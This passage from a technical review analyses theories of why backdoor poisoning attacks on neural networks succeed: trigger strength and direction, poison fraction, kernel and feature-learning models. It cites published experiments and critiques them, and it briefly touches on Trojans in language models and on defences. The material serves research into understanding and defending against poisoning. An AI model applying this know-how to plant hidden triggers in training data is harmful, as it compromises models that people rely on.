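But a large network can fit a false label without learning the trigger. It might memorise an unusual stroke in one particular 1 and label that image a 5, which would give zero training error but no working backdoor. Manoj and Blum's theorem rules this out only when the number of poisoned examples is large compared with the VC dimension. For a deep network, the VC dimension is usually so large that the guarantee has no practical use. Manoj and Blum acknowledge that their results don't automatically extend to deep networks, where standard VC arguments can't explain success on new data. Extra capacity could even hinder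 the attacker by making it easier for the network to memorise poisoned images one by one.

Spare capacity doesn't explain clean-label attacks, because a network can fit correctly labelled images without using the trigger. When Turner and colleagues distorted their poisoned images, they made the patch more useful for classifying those images without increasing the network's capacity.

Capacity is also a poor predictor of which trigger will work best. In the three-pixel example, any change to the third pixel works if its weight can be large enough, but in practice small differences between triggers matter a great deal. In Wu and colleagues' tests of SIG, for example, narrow stripes worked far better than wide ones, although the network had enough capacity for either backdoor.

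Manoj and Blum define memorisation capacity relative to a set of possible triggers, so it can differ from one set to another. It counts how many triggers a model can accommodate but doesn't rank them. To predict that narrow stripes will work better than wide ones, a theory needs a number for each trigger, such as a bound based on how much clean images vary along the trigger's direction.

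## The view that the shape of the data decides

Other theorists think an attack succeeds when the trigger moves inputs to a region where ordinary inputs are rare, because a model can then learn the attacker's label for that region without changing its predictions elsewhere. This could explain why SIG's narrow stripes worked better than wide ones of the same strength. Photographs vary less along a pattern of narrow stripes, so the same α moves an image further from where photographs normally lie.

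### The adaptability hypothesis

In *Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis*, Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed that adding poisoned data to a training set will hardly change a model's predictions on the original data if the poisoned data is far from the original data. They got the idea from kernel-based models, which predict an input's label from the labels of the training examples and give nearby examples more weight.

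Suppose the weight of an example at distance d is exp(−d²/2), a common choice. An example at distance 1 then has weight 0.61, and one at distance 3 has weight 0.011. If a clean image has five correctly labelled neighbours at distance 1, a poisoned example at distance 3 supplies 0.4% of the total weight and can't change the prediction. At distance 1 it would supply 17%. A new image with the trigger is close to the poisoned examples and far from the clean ones, so it gets the attacker's label.

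Xian and colleagues report that experiments with deep networks on standard image datasets support the hypothesis. The reason it should hold for deep networks is less obvious, since they can learn features that change which inputs count as close. The hypothesis also includes no minimum distance between the two sets of data.

### How much overlap an attack can tolerate

Wang and colleagues, the same seven researchers with a different first author, tried to measure this. Their model has two classes, 1 and 0, and the attacker's target is 0. The attacker poisons each training example with probability π by adding αv to it and labeling it 0, whatever its true class. The learner estimates the probability that an input belongs to class 1. Its risk is the average loss from the gap between that estimate and the correct probability, which is 0 for every triggered input.

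They call an attack successful if, as the training set grows, the poisoned model's risks on clean and triggered inputs both stay within a constant multiple of a clean model's risk on clean inputs. This differs from having a high ASR. If the clean model's risk keeps falling towards zero, an attack that always fails on 1% of triggered inputs doesn't count as successful, but one whose risks are always ten times the clean model's does.

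Their upper bounds depend on two quantities. R is the poisoned model's risk on new data poisoned in the same way as its training data. The overlap h is the share of a class's inputs that lie more than α/4 from the class mean along the trigger direction, taking whichever class has the larger share. If the loss is simply the size of the gap, the bounds are:

risk on clean inputs ≤ (R + C × h) ÷ (1 − π)

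risk on triggered inputs ≤ (R + C × h) ÷ π

where C is a constant. If the trigger points away from the target class, the bounds hold only when it is long enough, which can mean up to four times the distance between the class means.

A stronger trigger reduces h, and so does a direction in which few inputs lie far from the mean. When the poison fraction π is 1%, the same overlap counts 99 times as heavily against the attack in the bound for triggered inputs as in the bound for clean ones. This fits Tajalli and colleagues' tests, where Adap-Patch's failures at π = 0.3% came with little change in clean accuracy.

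Wang and colleagues also prove lower bounds. If triggered inputs land among ordinary inputs of class 1, the training data give similar inputs two different labels, and no model can get both right. Let g be the lowest density of class 1 near the point that the trigger would carry onto the centre of class 1. With the same loss as before, and constants C₁ and C₂:

risk on clean inputs ≥ C₁ × π × g − C₂ × R

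risk on triggered inputs ≥ C₁ × (1 − π) × g − C₂ × R

For many learning methods, R approaches zero as the training set grows, leaving only the overlap. Success therefore depends on the poison fraction, the trigger and the data together. A small π can be enough if the overlap is tiny, and a large π may not be enough if images with the trigger still lie among clean ones.

The proofs assume that each class becomes less dense with distance from its mean in every direction, at least far from the mean. Bell-shaped distributions meet this condition. A class made of several separate clusters might not, if the trigger is just long enough to move inputs from one cluster into another.

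### An example in two dimensions

Wang and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with two bell-shaped classes. Class 1 is centred on (−3, 0) and the target class on (3, 0). Both have a variance of 3 horizontally and 1/2 vertically (standard deviations of 1.73 and 0.71), so the vertical axis is the low-variance direction.

Suppose the trigger moves class 1 inputs either straight up or to the left, away from the target class. A simple way to separate triggered inputs from clean ones is to draw a line halfway between the class's old and new centres. The table shows the share of triggered inputs that fall on the wrong side of this line.

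| Trigger strength (α) | Trigger points up | Trigger points left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 39% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 7.4% |

These figures measure overlap and don't predict error rates, because a model trained on fewer triggered inputs than clean ones wouldn't put its boundary exactly halfway. But they show why direction matters, since an upward trigger of strength 3 separates the data better than a leftward trigger of strength 5.

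Wang and colleagues trained a kernel-based model on 100 examples with π = 20%. They tried the same three trigger strengths at five angles, tested each model on 1,000 new inputs, and repeated the experiment 20 times. Errors on both clean and triggered inputs fell as the trigger got stronger. The angle greatly affected errors on triggered inputs, which were lowest when the trigger was vertical. It affected errors on clean inputs less, though these were higher when the trigger pointed away from the target class.

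A vertical trigger even did better than one pointing straight at the target class. This is a little surprising, because a trigger of strength 5 pointing at the target class moves the centre of class 1 to (2, 0), where a clean model would already predict the target class.

The upper bound is very loose here. For an upward trigger of strength 5, h is 7.7%, and dividing by π gives 39%. So even if R is zero and C is 1, the risk on triggered inputs is only guaranteed to be below 39%. The bound is more useful for ranking triggers than for predicting an ASR.

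### The best direction and the smallest trigger

For bell-shaped data in any number of dimensions, Wang and colleagues prove that the best trigger of a given strength points along the eigenvector of Σ with the smallest eigenvalue. Flynn and colleagues later reached the same conclusion about direction, but found that the strongest trigger isn't always the best.

Wang and colleagues also show that, in this best direction, the strength needed for success grows like √(ln n), where n is the number of training examples. This follows from their definition of success, which requires the overlap h to shrink as fast as a clean model's risk does as n grows. For a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation σ along the trigger, h is roughly exp(−α²/(32σ²)). If the clean model's risk falls like 1/√n, the two match when α = 4σ√(ln n). That is about 10.5σ for a thousand examples and 14.9σ for a million,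 so a thousand times as much data requires a trigger only 41% stronger. The required strength is also proportional to σ, so a weaker trigger is enough in a direction where the data varies less.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the data don't vary at all along some direction, a trigger of any strength above zero succeeds in that direction. They picture ordinary data lying on a horizontal line, with the trigger lifting inputs slightly above it. They think this result explains why attacks with invisible triggers can succeed, since images often occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values.

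This seems to conflict with Manoj and Blum's result that a limit on the weights can block a weak trigger because the two results make different assumptions about the learner. Wang and colleagues assume that the poisoned data are eventually about as easy to learn as clean data. For a very weak trigger, this requires a model whose output can switch classes after a tiny change in the input. A flexible model can do this with enough data, but regularisation may prevent it. Their theorem also applies as the training set grows without limit, so it doesn't guarantee that a barely visible trigger will work with 50,000 images.

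### Evidence from images and text

In their image experiments, Wang and colleagues put a square patch in the bottom right corner and varied its pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255. The patch was 2×2 on MNIST and 3×3 on CIFAR-10, and they poisoned 5% of the data. These are their results for a ResNet.

| Pixel value of the patch | 1 | 3 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean accuracy | 82% | 89% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
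| MNIST, accuracy on triggered images | 72% | 91% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | 82% | 81% | 87% | 90% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy on triggered images | 51% | 62% | 80% | 87% | 99% |

Accuracy on triggered images, the share that gets the attacker's label, rises with the patch's pixel value on both datasets, as the theory predicts. The MNIST results also show how weak a trigger can be, since a patch with a value of 10 is almost black.

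But MNIST also tests the theorem about directions that the data don't use, because its corner pixels are always dark. If the theorem applies, a patch with a value of 1 should succeed. That patch got the attacker's label on only 72% of images, and clean accuracy was 17 percentage points lower than with the brightest patch. Either this training set was far too small for the theorem to apply, or the network couldn't learn such a sharp change in output.

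The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues write that the patch replaced the original pixels, and they treat its pixel value as the trigger strength. This measure works on MNIST, where the corner is black. On a photograph with a bright corner, a patch with a value of 1 changes the image more than one with a value of 30. If the patch did replace the pixels, its pixel value doesn't measure trigger strength on CIFAR-10, and something else must explain why brighter patches worked better.

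Wang and colleagues also compared BadNets, WaNet, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10. For each dimension of the data, they measured how much the trigger changed it relative to that dimension's standard deviation. All the attacks except BadNets made larger relative changes in low-variance dimensions, which they take as confirmation that these attacks are more effective than BadNets.

The benchmark results contradict this. BadNets did far better than Adap-Patch in Tajalli and colleagues' tests, and far better than WaNet in Wu and colleagues' tests on PreAct-ResNet18 at π = 1%. Dividing by the standard deviation also tends to make changes look larger where the variance is low. A more direct test would give several triggers the same α, point them along eigenvectors with different eigenvalues, and compare their success rates.

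The theory also covers models that generate images or text. Wang and colleagues added an eleventh label to a model that draws digits and trained it to respond to that label by drawing a 7 with a square in the corner. The average squared difference between its images and the intended ones was below 0.01. In a translation model, an inserted trigger word produced the attacker's chosen word more than 96% of the time, and a standard measure of translation quality fell by only 0.3%. Both results fit the theory, but they are fairly weak tests of it, because the new label never occurs in ordinary data, which makes its separation complete, and neither experiment included a trigger that should fail according to the theory.

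### A convolutional network that learns a trigger and features

The bounds apply to almost any learning method, so they explain little about how a network learns the trigger. Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, study one small two-layer network in detail. They train only the first layer and keep the second layer's weights fixed.

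The artificial images consist of separate patches. One patch contains one of K equally common features, whose sign gives the true class. The other patches contain random noise. The attacker replaces one noise patch with the trigger and changes the label to the target class. The trigger is perpendicular to all the features, so learning it doesn't directly interfere with them.

According to Li and Liu, a pattern that appears more often or has larger values gets larger updates during training, so the network learns it sooner. In their model, each feature appears in 1/K of the images and the trigger appears in a share π. Their theorem guarantees high clean accuracy and a high ASR if the features have length 1 and πα² is much larger than 1/K. At π = 1%, this condition requires α to be well above 3.2 when K = 10, but only well above 1 when K = 100.

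So the trigger is easier to learn when the ordinary task depends on many features, because the trigger competes with each feature separately. This goes against the idea that SSBA did better on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10 because traffic signs of the same type look alike. Less varied images should have fewer features, which Li and Liu's theory implies would make an attack harder. But their theory doesn't cover SSBA, whose pattern differs from image to image.

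The poison fraction can also be too high. Poisoned images pair a feature from one class with the label of the other, which slows the network's learning of the ordinary task. The theorem therefore requires the poisoned share of the training set to shrink toward zero as the set grows, with enough poisoned images remaining to satisfy the condition above.

Li and Liu used MNIST training sets of different sizes to test the effect of the poison fraction. The table shows some of their results for BadNets.

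| ASR | π = 1% | π = 2% | π = 5% | π = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 images | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 69.0% |
| 4,000 images | 0.8% | 1.0% | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| 10,000 images | 79.2% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Clean accuracy was above 99% in every case. The larger sets needed a smaller poison fraction, but they also gave the network more training, since Li and Liu kept the other settings the same. With 5% of the data poisoned, ASR rose above 95% and stayed there after 26 epochs with 4,000 images and after 11 epochs with 10,000. These are nearly equal amounts of training, at 104,000 and 110,000 image presentations. The theory predicts this, because the time needed to learn the trigger depends on π. It doesn't explain the smallest set, where the same attack still failed at the end of training.

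These experiments are far from meeting the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires the number of training images, multiplied by K and by the square of the number of patches, to be much smaller than the square root of the number of values in a patch. For 10,000 images, each patch would need more than 100 million values, while a whole MNIST image has 784. The theorem shows that this kind of race can happen in a network that learns features, but its condition on π and α shouldn't be used to predict whether an attack on MNIST will work.

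### The sparse band between classes

Feng and colleagues look at a particular sparse region, the gap between two classes. They define it using a network's internal features. If z is the list of features for an image and μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of two classes, the band contains every z with

|(z − (μ₁ + μ₂)/2) · (μ₁ − μ₂)| ≤ ε

These are the points roughly halfway between the two averages, and ε sets the width of the band. Few ordinary images have features there. Feng and colleagues argue that relabelling a few examples in the band moves the boundary a lot, because little clean data constrains it. They report that one such example shifts the network's weights about ten times as much as a relabelled example from the middle of a class.

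The main theorem shows that the chance that a point in the band does not get the attacker's label falls exponentially as the number k of relabelled examples grows, while the loss of clean accuracy grows only in proportion to k/N, where N is the size of the training set. In the experiments, the model gave the attacker's label to more than 95% of the points in the band after training with five to ten poisoned examples.

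The proof treats each poisoned example as a small push on the boundary. A point in the band is at most ε short of getting the attacker's label, so it changes sides once the pushes add up to more than ε. If the pushes are independent and have a positive average, a standard inequality shows that their sum is very unlikely to fall far below its expected value. Clean accuracy drops only slightly because few clean images are close enough to the boundary to change sides.

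This depends on strong assumptions: the classifier is linear in the features, its loss has a single well-defined minimum, and the poisoned examples don't affect one another's influence. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about the loss is strong. They also assume that each poisoned example pushes the boundary the way the attacker wants on average, which is a large part of what a theory of attack success should explain.

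In their formulas, the size of each push is proportional to 1/N, because a single example matters less in a larger training set. If N doubles and the band stays the same width, the attacker needs about twice as many examples to move the boundary by ε. The theorem therefore supports the claim that poisoning a small fraction of the training set can be enough, but not that a fixed small number of examples is enough for any dataset.

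Feng and colleagues' attack, which is based on this theory, had an attack success rate of at least 94% on three convolutional networks with only 0.01% of the data poisoned, which is five images in CIFAR-10. The loss of clean accuracy was mostly negligible on CIFAR-10 but was 2.2 to 7.6 percentage points on Tiny ImageNet, although they describe the loss as negligible. Ten poisoned images among 100,000 shouldn't reduce accuracy that much if the loss is proportional to k/N, so the training settings may be partly responsible.

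The high success rate may not come entirely from the poisoned images. The attackers optimise the trigger on another network beforehand, so it might change some answers even in a clean network with no backdoor. Measuring the trigger's effect on such a network would show how much the five poisoned images added.

Feng and colleagues compare their poison fraction with the smallest fraction at which older attacks pass 90% ASR. The next table compares three of those baselines with independent results on CIFAR-10. All use ResNet-18 or the closely related PreAct-ResNet18.

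| Attack | Minimum π according to Feng and colleagues | Tajalli and colleagues | DSA benchmark | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 7% | 100% ASR at π = 0.3% | 100% at 0.5% | 74.7% at 1%, 95.0% at 10% |
| Blended | 7% | 94.8% at 0.3% | 92.0% at 0.5% | 93.3% at 0.5% |
| WaNet | 10% | 95.3% at 2% | Not tested | 89.7% at 10% |

The figures for BadNets and WaNet are plausible under Wu and colleagues' training settings. The figure for Blended looks far too high, since the attack passed 90% in all three benchmarks with 0.5% of the data poisoned or less. Elsewhere in their paper, Feng and colleagues give a range of 0.5% to 7% for the three attacks. The new attack needs about a thirtieth of the poison that BadNets needed in Tajalli and colleagues' result, which is a large improvement but much smaller than the 700-fold one that the 7% baseline suggests.

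Feng and colleagues' theory also differs from the adaptability hypothesis on where a trigger should send images. Both favour sparse regions, but Xian and colleagues want the poisoned data far from all clean data, while Feng and colleagues' band lies between two classes, close to the boundary. An experiment could compare two triggers that send images to equally sparse regions, one between the classes and one beyond them. If only sparseness matters, the two triggers should work equally well.

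### Distance in pixels and distance in features

All of these theories need a way to measure the distance between images. Pixel distance is an obvious choice because researchers can compute it before training, but it doesn't always match how close two images are in the network. Moving a bird a few pixels to the left changes thousands of pixel values, yet a good network gives almost the same answer. A faint trigger can hardly change the pixels but change the network's features a great deal.

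Wang and colleagues note that their inputs can be internal features instead of pixels. This makes the distances more relevant but creates two problems. The theorems assume a constant trigger, which moves every input by the same αv, but the same patch usually changes the features of different images by different amounts. The features also change during training, so measuring them in a clean network may give a different answer from measuring them in the attacked network.

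Measuring a network's features after an attack can't show why the attack succeeded. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) report in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* that networks trained on poisoned data tend to give poisoned and clean images clearly separate features. Li and Liu similarly found that triggered CIFAR-10 images didn't cluster with clean images of the target class, even though the network gave both the same label. These findings seem to support the view that separation matters, but the separation may be a result of learning the backdoor, since a network that has learned it must respond to the trigger somehow.

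Qi and colleagues asked whether the separation is unavoidable and designed two attacks, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, to reduce it. Adap-Patch is unreliable, as the theory suggests. But Adap-Blend reached an attack success rate of at least 92% on CIFAR-10 at all three poison fractions in the DSA benchmark, so suppressing the separation doesn't necessarily ruin an attack.

Even in pixel space, the assumption of a constant trigger excludes WaNet and Input-aware, and random cropping during training can break it for an ordinary patch too. The theorems best fit a patch in a dark corner of an uncropped MNIST image.

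A harder problem for this view is that success varies even when the data and the trigger stay the same. When Wu and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, BadNets worked on VGG-19 but failed on MobileNetV3, although the overlap in pixels was identical. In Wang and colleagues' bounds, only R, the model's risk on poisoned data, can account for the difference. But R can be low even when the attack fails completely, because at π = 1%, getting every triggered image wrong adds only one percentage point to the network's total error. The upper bound on triggered inputs divides R by π, so it guarantees success only if the network has already learned the trigger well.

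## The view that training turns the trigger into a strong feature

Some researchers think an attack succeeds when training turns the trigger into a feature that the network relies on. This could explain why the same poisoned images work on one network and fail on another, since two networks can learn different features from the same data.

### Hats, antlers and red squares

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that a trigger is one more feature of the training data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cats and left the labels unchanged, so anyone checking the dataset would have found correctly labelled cats in hats. Networks trained on these images tended to classify an image as "cat" when a hat appeared on something else.

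Some features work as triggers without any attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet network predict "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues also cite earlier work in which antlers made CIFAR-10 networks more likely to predict "deer". A detector that uses only the training set cannot distinguish a planted hat from a natural antler. They conclude that every detection method has to assume something about the data or the attack, and that an attack that violates the assumption can evade detection.

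This seems right, though a defender usually knows more than the dataset shows. For example, someone who finds the same red square on 500 unrelated photographs has reason to be suspicious even without a theory of image data.

### Measuring a feature's strength

Khaddaj and colleagues choose their own assumption: of all the features that appear in the same number of training images, the trigger is the strongest. To define strength, they use the margin, which is the network's score for an image's label minus its highest score for any other class. Let g(k) be the average margin on images with the feature when exactly k training images have it. The strength at k is the gain from one more such image:

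s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A feature is strong if each extra training image containing it helps the network a lot with other images that contain it. A rare breed of dog is a strong feature, while sky is a weak one. To measure a trigger's strength, the researchers put a small red square on 1% of CIFAR-10 images, gave them all the same label, and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data, which contained different numbers of poisoned images. The margin on poisoned images rose steadily with that number, while the margin on clean images didn't change.

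The argument for the assumption is short. If p images are poisoned, the strengths from k = 0 to k = p − 1 add up to g(p) − g(0), which is the total effect of the attack. A successful attack has a large total effect, so its strength must be high somewhere along the way. And if some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, that feature would make a better backdoor, so a detector would have no reason to prefer the planted one. (The owner of the network might disagree, since only one of the two has an attacker behind it.)

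Strength is a poor explanation of success. The same sum shows that total strength and success are nearly the same quantity, so saying that an attack worked because its trigger was strong is close to circular. Researchers also can't use strength to predict whether an attack will succeed, because they have to train many networks on the poisoned data to measure it.

The table shows the results of eight attacks on ResNet-9, a small residual network, trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers put the trigger on every test image, including those of the target class, so a perfect attack would leave accuracy at 10%. For each training image, they also estimated how much one more poisoned image would raise its margin. The last column gives the chance that this estimate is higher for a random poisoned image than for a random clean one. Random guessing would give 50%.

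| Experiment | Type of attack | π | Accuracy on triggered images | Same, after the defence | Poisoned image ranks above clean one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dirty-label | 1.5% | 19.9% | 85.1% | 99.9% |
| 2 | Dirty-label | 5% | 12.9% | 83.1% | 60.9% |
| 3 | Dirty-label | 1.5% | 49.6% | 84.1% | 98.0% |
| 4 | Dirty-label | 5% | 10.7% | 83.7% | 97.7% |
| 5 | Clean-label | 1.5% | 75.6% | 83.7% | 99.9% |
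| 6 | Clean-label | 5% | 41.9% | 84.8% | 99.9% |
| 7 | Clean-label, no adversarial distortion | 5% | 71.7% | 84.0% | 97.0% |
| 8 | Clean-label, no adversarial distortion | 10% | 52.1% | 84.7% | 98.3% |

The defence searches for a group of images that raise one another's margins as much as possible, removes the images that appear most often in such groups, and retrains the network. It worked in all eight experiments but reduced clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. It removed 10% of the training set, or 20% in experiment 2, so it also discarded many clean images.

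The assumption failed in Experiment 2, where the attack worked very well but the trigger's measured strength was about zero. A random half of the data contained around 1,250 poisoned images, enough for the network to have already learned the trigger, so one more image made no difference. When the researchers trained on 30% of the data instead, the figure in the last column rose to 99.3%. A trigger can therefore be strong at one number of poisoned images and have no strength at a higher one, and the assumption holds only if strength is measured where adding a poisoned image still makes a large difference.

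In experiment 5 the attack mostly failed. The network still classified 75.6% of triggered images correctly, compared with about 87% of clean ones, yet the ranking separated the poisoned images from the clean ones almost perfectly. The ranking compares the trigger's effect on poisoned and clean images. It doesn't compare the trigger with every other feature or show that the effect is large enough to change the network's answer.

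### How early the network learns the trigger

The speed at which a network learns a trigger is easier to measure than the trigger's strength. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the training loss. In every case the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and it fell faster for attacks with a higher success rate. For six of the attacks, including BadNets, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. Li and colleagues used no data augmentation. Wu and colleagues blamed augmentation for the slow learning of BadNets in some of their runs.

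Li and colleagues think networks learn poisoned images faster because the backdoor is the easier task. Some clean images take many passes to learn, while the poisoned images all share one pattern and one label. Their defence uses this difference by picking out the 1% of images with the lowest loss early in training, then training the network to do badly on them. Across ten attacks, this brought ASR close to the level of guessing. Deleting low-loss images early in training was not enough, because some poisoned images still had a high loss and several attacks could succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images.

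However, faster learning doesn't always mean a more successful attack. The loss fell more slowly for Latent Backdoor, yet this attack reached 100% ASR on CIFAR-10 in Pang and colleagues' tests. Cinà and colleagues' backdoor learning slope, another measure of speed, also predicted ASR poorly in ResNet-18. Fast learning may therefore be a common sign that a backdoor is forming, but it doesn't explain why one trigger is easier to learn than another.

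### What a kernel can calculate

To explain that, a theory has to describe how one training image affects the network's answer to another. Lazy training makes this possible. A lazily trained network behaves like a kernel-based model whose measure of similarity between images is the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here ∇f(x) lists how much a slight change in each weight would change the output for x. If K is large for two images, a weight change that raises the output for one also raises it for the other.

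Hayase and Oh (2022), in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, use this to work out the effect of adding one poisoned example p to the training set. The output for a triggered test image a changes by

(K′(p, a) ÷ K′(p, p)) × (label of p − old output for p)

where K′ is the part of the kernel that the clean data leave undetermined. Suppose the old output is −1 for both images and the poisoned label is +1. If the ratio is 1, the output for the test image rises by 2, to +1, and the attack works on it. If the ratio is 0.3, the output rises only to −0.4 and the attack fails. A consequence is that a fainter trigger on the training image can have more effect, because the bottom of the ratio shrinks faster than the top.

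The effect of a trigger depends heavily on the choice of kernel. The Laplace kernel, a standard alternative to the neural tangent kernel, gives most weight to nearby examples, as the adaptability hypothesis assumes. Hayase and Oh compared the two kernels on an artificial dataset with two long parallel rows of clean points and one poisoned point near the middle of a row. The kernels made similar predictions on clean data, but the trigger changed the prediction along the whole row with the neural tangent kernel and for only one test point with the Laplace kernel. The data were the same in both cases, so their shape alone can't explain the difference.

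They then tested the theory on a real network, a WideResNet that classified CIFAR-10 images as trucks or deer. The trigger was a pattern of faint vertical stripes. They used kernels to design ten poisoned images, trained the network on them together with the clean data, and measured ASR. Without the poisoned images, ASR was 5.5%.

| Source of the kernel used to design the ten images | ASR in the real network |
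|---|---|
| The network after training on clean data | 72.1% |
| An infinitely wide network | 23.1% |
| The network with its random starting weights | 11.3% |
| No kernel (ordinary images with the usual trigger) | 21.3% |

The images designed with the starting weights did worse than ordinary poisoned images. A truly lazy network would keep the same kernel throughout training, so all three kernels should have done about equally well, at least in a wide enough network. The difference is good evidence that the features a network learns affect which poison works on it.

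The best kernel came from a network that had seen only clean data, so its features came from learning about trucks and deer. Its results therefore aren't evidence that a network forms a new feature for the trigger. The kernel also overestimated the attack's success. With ten poisoned images, it predicted an attack success rate of 95.2%, while the network's actual rate was 72.1%. With one poisoned image, it predicted 85.2%, while the actual rate was 11.0%.

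Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, use the same kernel to compare two ways of fine-tuning a language model. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and learns a correction that can change each layer in only a few directions. They prove that, in an infinitely wide network, LoRA's kernel is no larger than that of full fine-tuning as long as LoRA's starting weights are small, which they usually are. They infer that LoRA should resist backdoors better but suffer more from poisoning meant only to lower accuracy, and they report experiments that agree.

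The proof covers networks that differ in a single layer, a setting very different from a real language model. The result fits the capacity view equally well, because LoRA has far fewer weights to train.

### A model with one trainable feature

Kernel theories of lazy training can't describe a network that builds a new feature. Seddik and Seddik study a model with such a feature that is small enough to solve exactly. The clean inputs form two bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance Σ, one centred on μ with label +1 and the other on −μ with label −1. The attacker takes a share π of the +1 class, moves those inputs by αv, and labels them −1, so the poisoned inputs form a third cloud centred on μ + αv.

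The classifier is a single "quadratic neuron":

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The model predicts +1 when f(x) is positive. The middle term is β/2 times the square of the input's position along a direction u. Without this term, the model would be an ordinary linear classifier. Training sets w, β and c to minimise the average squared difference between f(x) and the label.

Seddik and Seddik compare two versions. In the linear version, which represents lazy training, β is always 0. In the feature-learning version, u points in the direction that responds most to the trigger relative to the spread of the data.

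S is the distance from the centre of a class to the boundary, in standard deviations, so a clean model's accuracy is Φ(S), the share of a standard bell curve that lies below S. With S = 1.5, accuracy is 93.3%. T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) converts the trigger's strength into the same units, so the trigger moves an input by A = αT standard deviations. T is therefore larger in low-variance directions, although Seddik and Seddik say the opposite. The main results assume a hidden trigger, one that a clean classifier would ignore.

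### Why poison switches on a detector

Before the attack, both classes are centred on zero along u. The squared term has the same average in each, so it carries no information about the label and training sets β to 0. The poisoned cloud is centred A standard deviations away along u, which makes its squared term much larger, and all its labels are −1. A large square has become a sign of the label −1, and training responds with a negative β. For small π, it is about

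β ≈ −πA² × (1 + 2S²) ÷ (2(1 + S²))

For a triggered input, u·x is about A, so the squared term changes the score by (β/2)A², which is proportional to πA⁴. The linear part of the model also has a weight in the trigger's direction, which grows in proportion to πA. The trigger moves an input by A, so the linear part changes the score in proportion to πA². Doubling the trigger's strength multiplies the linear effect by 4 and the quadratic effect by 16.

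The detector works only if u responds to the trigger. A random direction in d dimensions typically has 1/√d of the largest possible overlap with the trigger. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the overlap would be about 1.8% of the maximum, and a frozen random feature would barely detect the trigger. This is why the linear version can stand in for a lazily trained network.

### How strong the trigger has to be

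For small π, Seddik and Seddik derive simple formulas for the trigger strength needed to reach a given ASR:

linear version: α ≈ (1/T) × (2q/π)^(1/2)

feature-learning version: α ≈ (1/T) × (4q/π)^(1/4)

Here q = κ ÷ (1 − κ) and κ = S(S + z) ÷ (1 + 2S²), where z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the target ASR. For a target of 90%, z is 1.28. With S = 1.5, κ is 0.759 and q is 3.14. Setting T = 1 then gives these strengths:

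| π (share of the source class) | Linear version | Feature-learning version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 0.1% | 79 | 11 | 7.5 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 19 | 13.3 |

When π falls by a factor of 100, the linear version needs a trigger ten times stronger, while the feature-learning version needs one only about three times stronger, and the gap keeps growing as π shrinks. Seddik and Seddik warn that estimates based on lazy models will understate the risk from a small amount of poison. They suggest that the same mechanism may help explain why so few poisoned documents are enough to plant a Trojan in a language model.

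These formulas are limits for very small π, and at π = 1% the feature-learning formula underestimates the strength an attacker needs. In the exact solution, a strength of 6 gives an ASR of about 80%, and reaching 90% requires nearly 8. The linear figure of 25 is accurate, so the true ratio at 1% is closer to 3 than to 4. The approximation is much better at 0.01%, where a strength of 19 gives an ASR of about 89%.

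### Why success has a ceiling and accuracy hardly moves

ASR in this model never reaches 100%, however strong the trigger gets. For small π, it levels off at Φ((1 + S²)/S), which is 98.5% when S = 1.5. This limit is the same with and without feature learning.

This ceiling comes from training with squared loss, which is lowest when the output for a poisoned input is exactly −1, so training doesn't push the output any further. With a very strong trigger, the average output for triggered inputs is −1. But the model still needs its weight along the line between the two classes to classify clean inputs, and triggered inputs vary along that line as much as clean ones do. With S = 1.5, this variation gives the output a standard deviation of 0.46, so zero is about 2.2 standard deviations from the average and 1.5% of triggered inputs fall on the wrong side of it. Most image classifiers use a logarithmic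 loss, which keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the training label, so they may not have this ceiling.

The poison has little effect on overall clean accuracy. It shifts the boundary slightly towards the source class, so the model makes more errors on that class and fewer on the target class. These changes cancel to first order in π, leaving an overall loss of accuracy proportional to π². With S = 1.5 and π = 1%, accuracy falls by about 0.28 percentage points in the source class and rises by the same amount in the target class. A defender could in principle detect this by checking each class separately, but in most test sets the difference would be too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

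### How much the experiments test

The theory's central assumption is that u already points at the trigger, so Seddik and Seddik also trained u together with everything else, using π = 10% and S = 1.5. The learned direction had 95% of the maximum overlap when the trigger's strength was 4, and 64% when it was 16. In both cases, ASR was within three percentage points of the ASR the best direction would give. A partly aligned feature can be enough because, by their estimate, the detector matters more than the linear part once the overlap exceeds π^(1/4) of its maximum. When π is 1%, that threshold is 32%.

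This is encouraging, but the calculation assumed unlimited data and a lot of poison. In a two-class training set of 50,000 images, a π of 0.01% is two or three images. Training would have to use those few examples to find the right direction among thousands, starting from a feature that barely responds to the trigger. The theory leaves out this step, which may well determine whether a real attack succeeds.

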